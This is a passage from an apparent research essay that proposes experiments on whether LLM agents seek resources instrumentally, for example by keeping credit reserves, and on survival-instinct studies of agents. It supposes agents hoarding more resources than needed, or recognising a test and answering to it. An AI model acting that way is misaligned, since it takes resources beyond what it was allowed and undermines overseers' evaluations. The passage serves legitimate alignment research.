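The small holding cost ensures that the agent has only a precautionary reason to save. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025) sets the return on savings in its model too low for a rational agent to build them up for any other reason.

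If the agent's reserve followed the table, this would support the claim that agents pursue resources when they have reason to and stop at a target level. The experimenter should then repeat the test with unrelated goals, such as proving theorems or designing gardens. Similar results would be evidence of convergence across final goals, which data on firms can't provide.

An agent that kept 30 credits in every condition would probably be following a habit, like the simple saving rules in the financial advice. Keeping nothing even when refills were expensive would count against the claim for that agent. The most worrying result would be if an agent kept credits when refills had no surcharge, or kept 250 of its 300. This would suggest a preference for holding more resources than it needs, but the agent might also have misunderstood the rules. The experimenter could check this by asking other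 copies of the same model to calculate the best reserve. If they got it right, misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation.

A version with many rounds could show whether the agent spends its reserve when a small allowance arrives. Another version could test for the conflict between managers and owners. Any credits the agent didn't keep would go to another team, whose pages don't count towards the agent's goal. An agent that kept about 50 credits in the original test but all 100 in this one would be acting like the manager who owned 5% of her firm.

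The instructions shouldn't mention saving or survival, because an agent that then saves may only be obeying them. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) went further and gave its agents no goal. It only described a world in which they could share energy, attack others to steal it, or use it to create offspring. This avoids that problem, but without a final goal we can't tell whether an agent wants energy as a means to something else.

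Models have also probably read many textbook problems about how much stock a shop should order, so they might recognise the test and give the textbook answer. A more realistic version could adapt an existing business simulation. In *E-Commerce Bench*, for example, the experimenter could make the number of satisfied customers the score, remove the advice about working capital, and vary how long the agent waits for its revenue and how much it costs to borrow in the meantime.
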